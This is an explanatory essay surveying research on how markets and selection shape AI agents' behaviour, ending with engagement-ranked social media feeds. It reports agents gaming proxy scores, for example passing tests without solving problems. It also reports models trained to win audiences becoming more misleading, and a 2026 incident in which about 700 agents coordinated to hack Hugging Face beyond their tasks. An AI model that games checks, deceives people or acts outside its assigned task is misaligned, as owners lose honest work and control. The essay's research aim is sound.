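A market doesn't need rulers or superintelligences to discipline AI. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studies AI agents that work for ordinary firms. The study uses a general equilibrium model, in which wages and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

Of a firm's computing capacity *A*, the agent diverts an amount *b* to raising its proxy score and uses the rest for useful work. A software agent might, for instance, spend capacity on passing tests without solving the problem behind them. The owner knows what the agent is after but can't control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

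*J* = *m*(*X*) Π(*A* − *b*; *p*, *w*) + *f*(*b*).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Π(*A* − *b*; *p*, *w*) | The firm's profit when useful capacity is *A* − *b*, the product sells at price *p* and the wage is *w* |
| *X* | Diverted capacity in all firms together |
| *m*(*X*) | The share of profit that firms expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits all of them |
| *f*(*b*) | The proxy score, equal to *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀) |

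The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent cares about the score, and *b*₀ how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. At the best choice of *b*, if the agent diverts anything at all,

*m*(*X*) Π*ₐ* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

Π*ₐ* is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting another unit, and the right side is what that unit adds to its score. If the left side is larger even when *b* is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned aim and never act on it.

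Wages affect agents' incentive to divert capacity because firms combine useful AI work with human labour, and the number of workers is fixed. If the agents in every firm divert half their capacity, firms want fewer workers at the old wage, so the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so each agent has more to lose by diverting another unit. Pinter calls this price discipline.

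With the parameter values in Pinter's main illustration, halving useful capacity lowers wages by 13% and raises the profit from another unit of useful work by 74%. If wages had stayed the same, that profit would still have risen by 59%, because useful capacity has become scarce. The restraint comes mostly from this scarcity, but falling wages strengthen it, so it protects workers partly by cutting their pay.

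Automation makes that tension clearer. In another example, Pinter reduces the share of tasks that need human labour from 65% to 55% and holds AI capacity fixed. Output rises by about 5% and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI work has become more valuable. But wages fall by 11%, so workers have less to spend even though the agents behave better by the owners' standard.

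Price discipline also depends on the agent caring about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter holds the agent's aims fixed, although other economists have built models in which they evolve. Firms in the main model also can't produce anything without useful AI work, so the last useful unit is always too valuable to divert.

### When one loss hits every firm

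Diversion can also do damage outside the firm. Pinter gives the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of how an agent's unauthorised actions can affect other companies. In the model, a loss that hits every firm occurs with probability

*q*(*X*) = 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how sensitive the risk is to total diversion. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction *ρ* of their income, so the expected share of profit is *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

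The loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. A coding agent, for example, has already passed its test by the time the firm loses income. So when agents elsewhere divert more and *m* falls, useful work becomes less rewarding than the score, and each agent has a reason to divert more too. If the loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear.

With a strong enough feedback, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. Pinter's main illustration has three equilibria:

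| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |

The agents are identical in all three equilibria. In the low equilibrium, they expect others to divert little, so they expect firms to keep most of their profits, which makes useful work worth doing. In the high equilibrium, they expect the profits to disappear, so they pursue the score, which makes the loss almost certain. The middle equilibrium is fragile because if agents expected slightly more than 35% diversion, their choices would produce even more, and their expectations would then rise towards 87%.

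The high equilibrium is worst for everyone who depends on output, even though no agent is trying to cause a loss. A single agent that diverted less would hardly change the risk. The situation resembles the two-firm game, except that here it would be worthwhile for each agent to behave well if the others did.

Pinter's illustration is extreme, because the common loss destroys 99% of output. The outcome also depends on *ψ*, which measures how much the agents care about their scores. With the other parameters unchanged, low and high diversion are both possible when *ψ* is between about 0.017 and 0.027. Above that range, only high diversion is possible.

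### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Pinter next lets owners decide how much AI capacity to install. Each owner correctly foresees how much its own agent will divert, but takes wages and the common risk as given. If there is one sector and the risk feedback isn't strong enough for extra diversion to fully sustain itself, owners install too much capacity for three reasons.

When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more. More total diversion also raises the common risk, which weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work and harms everyone directly. In Pinter's example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that effects like the one on wages don't cancel out in markets with imperfect information. The wage effect disappears if firms hire their workers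 before the agents allocate capacity, but the two effects of risk remain.

Adding a second sector can reverse the result. Suppose the economy makes a final product from software and devices, and the software agents divert much of their effort from useful work. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which makes useful work on it more profitable, so the software agents divert less. The device makers' owners ignore this benefit to others, so they may invest too little.

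In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61% of their capacity and the device agents only 0.25%. Adding a little capacity in software raises total diversion and makes people worse off, while adding it in devices does the opposite. About 94% of the gain from devices comes from the price effect, and not from lower risk. The gain disappears if buyers can easily use devices in place of software, because the price of software then rises too little.

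A charge on AI capacity can therefore make people better or worse off. In the example, a small charge on software helps and the same charge on devices hurts. A common charge on both helps, as it did in all 27 variants of the example that Pinter tried. Expanding device capacity helped in 25 of them. A government that couldn't tell the sectors apart might do better to charge both than to guess which one to charge, though variants of a single invented example are weak evidence about real economies.

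### Paying to check the agent

Owners can also spend on verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for code that doesn't do what it should. In Pinter's model, verification lowers *ψ*, the weight on the score. If all firms verify more and keep their capacity unchanged, agents divert less, but people aren't necessarily better off. Useful production grows, wages rise, and the higher wages undo part of the improvement. If there were no common risk, owners would spend slightly too much on verification.

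Moving money from capacity to verification works better. A small shift from the split that owners choose themselves leaves useful output unchanged at first, because better control makes up for the lost capacity. Diversion falls, which lowers the common risk, and agents then do more useful work, so people gain from both the lower risk and the extra work. No single owner has a reason to make the shift, because each owner's effect on the common risk is tiny.

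One provider might also control the agents that many firms use. Such a provider would take into account that diversion lowers the wages its client firms pay, which makes diversion more attractive, and that it endangers those firms' profits, which makes diversion less attractive. Either effect can be larger, so the model gives no general reason to prefer many small providers to a few large ones.

### Where the reassuring numbers come from

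Everything so far depends on parameter values that nobody has measured. Pinter asked four language models, labelled as versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, to estimate them for an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three assessments, estimating how much the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

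Their central answers look reassuring. Each of the twelve implies a single equilibrium. Diversion ranges from 1% to 6.6% of capacity, and the yearly probability of a common loss ranges from 0.1% to 1.3%. Feedback from the common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

The low diversion, however, mostly reflects what the language models assumed at the start. Pinter acknowledges that the economic model adds only how much the common risk increases diversion and whether a second equilibrium could exist. The twelve answers are also not independent, because three came from each language model and some later answers referred to earlier messages, although each was supposed to come from a fresh chat. Pinter chose other important values without asking the language models, including how quickly extra diversion stops raising the score.

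Less favourable answers give much worse results. The language models also described 36 scenarios, and in two of them the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter found three equilibria by combining values from the ranges in a single response, though no language model had proposed that combination. Even with the central answers, the risk accumulates over time. If a yearly risk of 1.3% stayed constant, the chance of at least one common loss in ten years would be about one in eight.

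The model therefore shows that prices can restrain misaligned agents, but not that they do so enough in practice. Pinter suggests estimating the model with data on how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to wages, prices and the rewards their owners set.

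## Does competition select for behaviour nobody asked for?

Pinter's model keeps the agents' aims fixed. Over a longer period, competition can change which agents are in use, because firms drop unprofitable ones and copy profitable ones. Alchian's argument about firms would then apply to AI systems, and traits that no owner wants could spread among them. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from small artificial markets and from theory.

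### Twenty sellers of arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which twenty AI agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. A typical problem was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

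Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

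Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about how the market paid. The agents had no memory and got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they couldn't scheme or try to adapt. The two markets were about equally harsh at the start, with the average agent losing a little over 200 units a round in each.

The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

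| | Right answers, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market with token charges, accuracy collapsed although nothing in the payment rule penalised it. The language model does arithmetic much better when it writes out the steps, so accuracy was tied to token use. The correlation between the two was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong within each condition. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working and most of the right answers. One surviving prompt included the line "You are a silent calculator", and another declared that "Silence is mandatory". Where errors cost money, prompts told agents to double-check their calculations.

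The last row of the table is a neutral condition, in which the experimenters removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors, so prompts changed but success made no difference. Accuracy rose to 67%, perhaps because a language model that rewrites instructions tends to make them more elaborate, though with only ten runs the rise could also be chance. About half of the improvement in the market with fines might therefore have happened without selection, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute that market's rise in token use to selection. The collapse under token charges is stronger evidence for selection, because it happened despite any tendency for prompts to become more elaborate. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

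An obvious objection is that the experimenters set a bad payment rule, since anyone who pays for answers without checking them should expect bad answers. Pilgrim and colleagues concede that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They reply that most real AI systems do pay for tokens, and that buyers of some kinds of work can't or don't check the results.

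If agents paid both charges and the fine for an error were 500, buyers would have to catch about two thirds of the errors for careful agents to come out ahead. This estimate compares the typical survivors of the two markets. The careful agent writes 283 more tokens per answer but makes 84 fewer errors per hundred answers, so it does better if an error costs more than about 337 units on average. Buyers would also have to pay more than 100 per answer, or both agents would go bankrupt. The experimenters haven't run such a market. The objection is right that the experiment can't tell us how often real buyers use payment rules this bad. But bad rules usually do damage because people respond to them, and this one did the same damage even though nobody could respond to it.

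### Winning over an audience

In the arithmetic market, selection worked on prompts. Developers can also train the model itself on the outputs that won, and El and Zou (2025) tried this in three settings in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of twenty invented people, each of whom compared two messages about the same product, candidate or article and picked one.

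El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what audience members had thought about each message. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o check new messages against the source material. The table shows results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

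| Arena | Model | Gain, in percentage points | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% and 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% and 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. Some of the inventions were small. A pitch for a watch case claimed that it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. In elections, the share of messages with populist rhetoric also rose by two to three percentage points. It is debatable whether this is harmful, and El and Zou grant that populism can express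 what people really feel.

The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise is from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The result for Qwen on social media is much harder to dismiss, because false posts nearly tripled.

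The description of the audience matters too. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by life story, the models again learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in elections didn't rise on average, and posts that encouraged risky behaviour became slightly rarer. This suggests that competition doesn't always push models towards lying.

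El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), which is very close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the training made pitches more attractive to people, but not that people liked the false claims in particular. The simulated customers also never receive the product, whereas real customers return goods, write reviews and sometimes sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could recognise and punish fabrications. A test over many purchases, with refunds, would be better evidence about markets than any number of single choices.

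### From lions to self-copying software

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, is the best-known early statement of the general worry. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many of them, base new ones on old ones and copy some more than others.

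Natural selection often produces selfish behaviour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of lions that kill cubs. Hendrycks therefore expected the AI systems that spread most to put their own survival and growth first. Humans could then end up like gorillas, which few people want to harm but whose needs conflict with human goals.

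The inference from selection to selfishness is the weak step in the argument, because whether a population becomes selfish depends on what makes its members spread. The agents in the arithmetic market met all three conditions, and selection made them cheap and useless, but it didn't make them seek anything for themselves.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model a case in which self-promotion does spread, although machines and people never compete directly. Firms own the machines and decide how much electricity to give them, so a firm can always unplug its machines. The software in each machine divides its output between goods for people and new machines. A machine with setting *h* first builds up to *h* copies of itself, then uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. Machines last one round, so the efficient setting is *h*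 = 1, where each machine replaces itself and makes as much as possible for people.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.1. If buyers can't tell these machines from the others, the machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity, and their number grows by 10% a round. If prices stayed the same, they would go from one in a thousand to as common as the original machines in about 73 rounds. The efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people get nothing.

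This would not happen if buyers could read the software perfectly, because they could pay less for machines that mostly copy themselves. Owners would then give those machines too little electricity to spread. This is an application of the first welfare theorem, which assumes that buyers know what they are trading.

Ely and Szentes' most surprising result is that people still get nothing in the cases in between, where buyers see an imperfect signal of how a machine performs. However accurate the signal, this is still the economy's only stable outcome, because a slightly greedy machine is hard to spot. Suppose a machine with *h* = 1 + *d* gains an advantage of *d* and faces an expected penalty of 10*d*² from lower prices. At *d* = 0.2 the penalty is 0.4, twice the advantage, so the machine dies out. At *d* = 0.05 the penalty is 0.025, half the advantage, so it spreads. Better monitoring would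 increase the 10, but a machine with a small enough *d* would still spread.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the collapse would take. If monitoring caught any advantage above 0.1% a round, one greedy machine in a thousand would need about 6,900 rounds to catch up with the original. People in the model also can't rewrite the software. At the end, machines and electricity are free and nobody can buy anything to consume, so anyone able to write one honest program would make a fortune. The theorem is a good argument for being able to inspect AI systems, but it doesn't reliably predict how people would respond to growing shortages.

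### Farms that refuse to trade

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) asks whether AI agents could keep one another in line without people in the process. In its farming game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and the farms that invest most are most likely to replace them.

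A farm that gives away half its beer therefore expands half as fast as one that keeps everything, and nothing the humans do with the beer helps the farm. Unless something offsets this disadvantage, farms that keep everything take over.

Refusing to trade with selfish farms could offset it, but this refusal may not last. In a population where everyone shares and refuses selfish partners, a farm that shares but trades with anyone does just as well, because nobody refuses it. Such lenient farms can become common by chance, and selfish farms then find plenty of partners. Chassang's remedy is a rule that also covers enforcement, so that farms refuse any partner without a rule like their own. He proves that farms with this rule, which he calls norm enforcers, can drive out any small group of newcomers.

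Norm enforcers can't resist a large group of selfish farms. Suppose enforcers give humans half their beer, and a share *u* of all farms is selfish. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − *u*, so on average it invests (1 − *u*)/2. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so on average it invests *u*. The two amounts are equal when *u* is one third, so selfish farms win if they make up more than a third of the population.

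This imbalance is decisive if agents keep changing at random. When such changes are rare, equally likely in both directions, and only one farm is replaced at a time, the long-run share of enforcers among *N* farms is

(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)),

where *s* is the share of beer that enforcers give away. With ten farms and *s* = ½, that is about 0.2%, and with more farms it is even smaller.

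Pragmatic enforcers stop enforcing when they are losing. In Chassang's mathematical version, they share and refuse partners only when they are a large enough majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms, so they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. If they give away half their beer when they share, they must wait until they make up at least two thirds of the population to start. With only these two types and very rare random changes, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. But humans get nothing whenever pragmatists are in the minority.

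Chassang also tested the rules on 100 farms run by OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna. Each farm followed a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that it revised after every round. To save money, he sped up the process by replacing 40 farms a round and giving each farm a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds. All the constitutions tell farms to send humans at least half their beer, except that pragmatic farms may send 30% when their partner doesn't share.

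| Constitution at the start | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: trades with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer: refuses farms that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer: also refuses farms that don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer: relaxes its rules when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

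Altruism declined quickly. Sharing lasted longer under simple enforcement and longer still under norm enforcement, where it then fell more steeply. By rounds 80 to 100, farms in all three treatments sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic farms shared more than either kind of unconditional enforcer throughout the 100 rounds, though their sharing also kept falling. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they turned down so many trades. Runs with a different language model, Qwen3-8B, gave a similar ranking.

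The farms seldom became openly selfish. More often, a principle about humans grew vaguer, merged with one about growth, or was replaced by notes on which seeds yielded most. Selection may explain only part of this, since the revisions also favoured facts about productivity. A run in which farms died and spread at random, like the neutral condition in the arithmetic market, would help separate the effect of selection from that of the revisions.

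Enforcement also depends on farms being able to read each other's constitutions. Chassang points out that a company can publish the principles its AI is meant to follow, but outsiders can't easily check whether the AI uses them in every decision. If an agent can pretend to share, the problem in Ely and Szentes' model returns, and small deviations are the hardest to catch. Chassang's scheme also needs many separate producers, because a company that grew both crops could ignore a boycott.

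### Help as a reward for good behaviour

Chassang's humans have no say after they write the first constitutions. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give humans a continuing role, because AI systems need their help after a breakdown. Copies of an AI system share the same software and often the same computers, so one fault can stop them all. If people prefer to restart the copies that have been useful to them, helping people works like insurance. It slows growth a little in normal times and prevents ruin when something goes wrong.

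*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why selection can favour such insurance. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rules in the other 20%, and only copies that did the rewarded thing reproduce. A single copy has its best chance of reproducing if it always finishes the task. But if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards rule-following. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rules.

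The same logic applies to human help, as a simple example shows. In a normal generation, a copy that serves only itself leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. One generation in five brings a breakdown, after which people restart 90% of the aligned copies and 10% of the others. If a fraction *f* of copies is aligned, long-run growth depends on

0.8 log(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.2 log(0.1 + 0.8*f*),

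which is highest at *f* = 0.7. Selection would thus favour a line in which 70% of copies are aligned, although none of them cares about people.

If people are worse at telling the copies apart and restart half of the selfish ones too, the best value of *f* falls to zero. Alignment disappears once 45% of the selfish copies come back, whether people restart them by mistake or the copies learn to restart themselves. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that alignment requires people to choose accurately enough whom to help, and AI systems to depend enough on that help.

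Both conditions can weaken. AI systems that invest in repairing themselves need people less, and a growing number of systems spreads a limited amount of human help more thinly. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, while everybody benefits from the good behaviour it encourages, so people are tempted to leave the checking to others. Few ordinary customers, for example, would investigate an AI company before deciding whether to renew a subscription.

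Punishment also has limits. If people restrict systems they judge selfish but sometimes judge wrongly, a mild penalty changes nothing, while a very harsh one can make faking or evasion more rewarding than obedience. Even where restrictions work, the good behaviour fades after they end unless something continues to reward it. Brennan and colleagues find that systems that have learned from experience to follow rules can similarly unlearn this if later training rewards only finished tasks, although systems with longer experience and better memory take longer to do so.

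Lo and Zhao's mechanism is plausible as long as companies decide which systems to restore. But the alignment that survives may not be enough, because selection can preserve some useful behaviour while people still end up worse off. A mild example would be a customer service system that helps just enough callers to keep its contract.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

All these models assume that AI systems evolve in some useful sense. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that this tells us much about the systems' character. Lewontin's three conditions apply equally to dog breeding and to life in the wild. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people controlled which dogs reproduced and often killed the aggressive ones. AI systems are in a similar position, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers decided what to build,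 and they normally try to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI development differs from natural evolution in other ways that limit blind selection. Engineers understand some of what they are changing and can redesign a system from scratch, whereas nature mostly makes small changes. Developers also copy ideas from rivals, so a system has no clear line of descent.

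They anticipate the reply that a clever system might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but argue that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, because the system would already have to be selfish. Natural selection could be the cause only if systems became slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and reversing the trend. That is a reasonable requirement, but the slightly greedy machines in Ely and Szentes' model show one way it could be met, provided that greed is rewarded and buyers can't measure it exactly.

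Boudry and Friederich don't claim that bred systems are safe, since people also bred fighting dogs and an army could breed AI for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computers and money. Boudry presented the argument to a wider audience in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

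There is a strong case that selfishness is not inevitable, but selecting for one trait can bring others with it. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. The arithmetic market selected in the same way, using a rule based only on cost. Human control over copying therefore protects people to the extent that somebody checks the traits that matter and will give up some profit to preserve them.

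### Evidence that could decide the question

The hacking incident of July 2026 is the closest thing to evidence from outside a designed market. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a way to share messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Chassang argues that ideas spread among them much as genes do, because later agents adopted the methods and even the mistaken beliefs of earlier ones. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it, while another judged the attack unethical and refused.

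This shows that unwanted behaviour can pass from agent to agent without a person choosing it. It is weaker evidence of selection, because the agents worked on similar tasks and many might have reached the same idea anyway. The reports also contain no sign that successful agents made full copies of themselves.

Company records could be more informative. Suppose a firm runs thousands of customer service agents and regularly replaces the most expensive ones with variants of the cheapest. Researchers would need to know which prompts and models the firm kept, what it measured when it chose them, and how often the agents gave customers wrong answers. If selection is producing unwanted behaviour, errors should rise mainly where nobody checks, even if each agent behaves the same from month to month. If errors rise because engineers shortened every agent's instructions, the cause is an ordinary management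 decision. Price data alone would not be enough, because AI sellers can start a price war by reacting to one another, with no change in which agents survive.

The firm could go further with a field experiment, introducing random checks in half its regions, chosen by lot, and replacing agents without regard to cost in a few others, as in the neutral condition of the arithmetic experiment. Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if managers noticed and removed the worst agents even where nobody had ordered checks. If the errors kept spreading in those regions until an outsider counted them, human control over copying would be doing little to protect customers.

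## What engagement ranking does to users and creators

Social media feeds are the best-documented case of a deployed system that may select for behaviour few people asked for, because researchers have found ways to change a feed and measure what happens. Most feeds use engagement ranking, in which a model predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and the feed puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

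The model bases its predictions on past reactions. If people reply more to angry posts, it learns to predict more replies for such posts, and the feed shows more of them. Creators notice which of their posts do well and write more like them. Those posts and people's reactions to them then become training data for the next version of the model.

### A reporter who follows the numbers

Suppose a reporter posts ten times a week about the town council. Nine posts explain its decisions, and one picks a fight with a councillor. An explanation gets 20 reactions per 1,000 views and a fight gets 30, so the feed shows each explanation to 2,000 people and each fight to 3,000.

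The reporter doesn't want to provoke anyone, but sets each week's mix of posts in proportion to the views each kind got the week before. The explanations got 18,000 views and the fight got 3,000, so the share of fights rises from 10% to 14%. It is above half after six weeks and about 94% after twelve. If an explanation is worth 3 to a reader and a fight is worth 1, the average value of a post falls from 2.8 to about 1.1 over the twelve weeks.

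Once other reporters do the same, they are all in the same position as the two firms. Readers have no more time than before, so each reporter gets roughly as many views as at the start, but any reporter who went back to explanations would get a third fewer views than the rest.

Real creators often care about more than views, and some earn a salary that doesn't depend on views. But software can drift in a similar way, and in most of El and Zou's tests it drifted towards misleading messages.

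### When engagement ranking still rewards quality

A post can be both informative and provocative. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who choose how much quality to put into a post and how many tricks, such as sensational headlines, to use. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip any post that would leave them worse off than seeing no post.

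In a simple version, two creators compete for identical users. A post with quality *q* and tricks *g* produces engagement *q* + *g* and gives the user a benefit of 1 + *q* − *g*. Quality costs the creator *q*, tricks are free, and the creator whose post the feed picks earns 1. Each creator adds tricks until the user's benefit falls to zero, at *g* = 1 + *q*, because any more would make the user leave. Engagement is then 1 + 2*q*, so the higher-quality post wins, as it would if the feed ranked by quality. Neither creator can settle on a fixed quality, because the other would go slightly higher. In equilibrium, each picks *q* at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the winning post has an average quality of two thirds.

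The table gives the model's averages for this case and three others.

| How the feed picks a post | Quality | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, tricks half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking can therefore reward quality fully and still leave users with no net benefit, because the tricks cancel out everything the quality adds. Users would be better off with a random choice among posts that nobody had put any effort into, as long as those posts had some value.

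The second row is more surprising, because quality falls when tricks take more effort. Creators still need tricks to win, so they have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort learning to game them. In this example, that would raise quality but leave users very slightly worse off.

Engagement ranking can do more harm when users differ. If some people tolerate far more clickbait than others, each creator aims at one group, and a small group doesn't justify much effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with ten well-separated groups and clickbait that takes no effort to add, where average quality is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67 when the feed ranks by quality. With enough groups, ranking by quality can also produce more engagement, so even a platform that cared only about engagement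 would have a reason to switch. It would first have to measure quality, which is much harder than counting clicks. Differences between users don't always hurt, and in some cases with two groups engagement ranking beats random choice.

The model predicts that creators who use more tricks also provide more quality, because they need it to keep users. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on a Twitter survey of 1,730 people, treating anger as the trick and likes as a measure of a tweet's quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed. But likes are themselves a form of engagement, so this may only show that anger earns likes. The model also assumes that users can tell at once whether a post is worth their time. Where they find out only afterwards, the risk of losing users restrains creators less.

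### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users what they thought of the ranking. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking had picked and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Each user then answered questions about every tweet, shown in random order.

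The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Users' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
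| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. Users said they slightly preferred its tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed. Engagement is therefore a usable proxy for what people want to read in general, but a poor one for politics, where the anger was greatest.

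The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that user had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply, and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. A feed can therefore give users what they ask for and still harm others, as the factory did when it sold buyers something they really wanted.

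The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The comparison may also understate the ranking's effect on content, because the ranking had already shaped the chronological feed. Creators had been writing for the ranked feed for years, and users had found some of the accounts they followed through it.

### Do feeds change political opinions?

The largest test of whether engagement ranking affects political attitudes took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes.

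*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that changed the ranking more selectively. The researchers didn't need X's permission because 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

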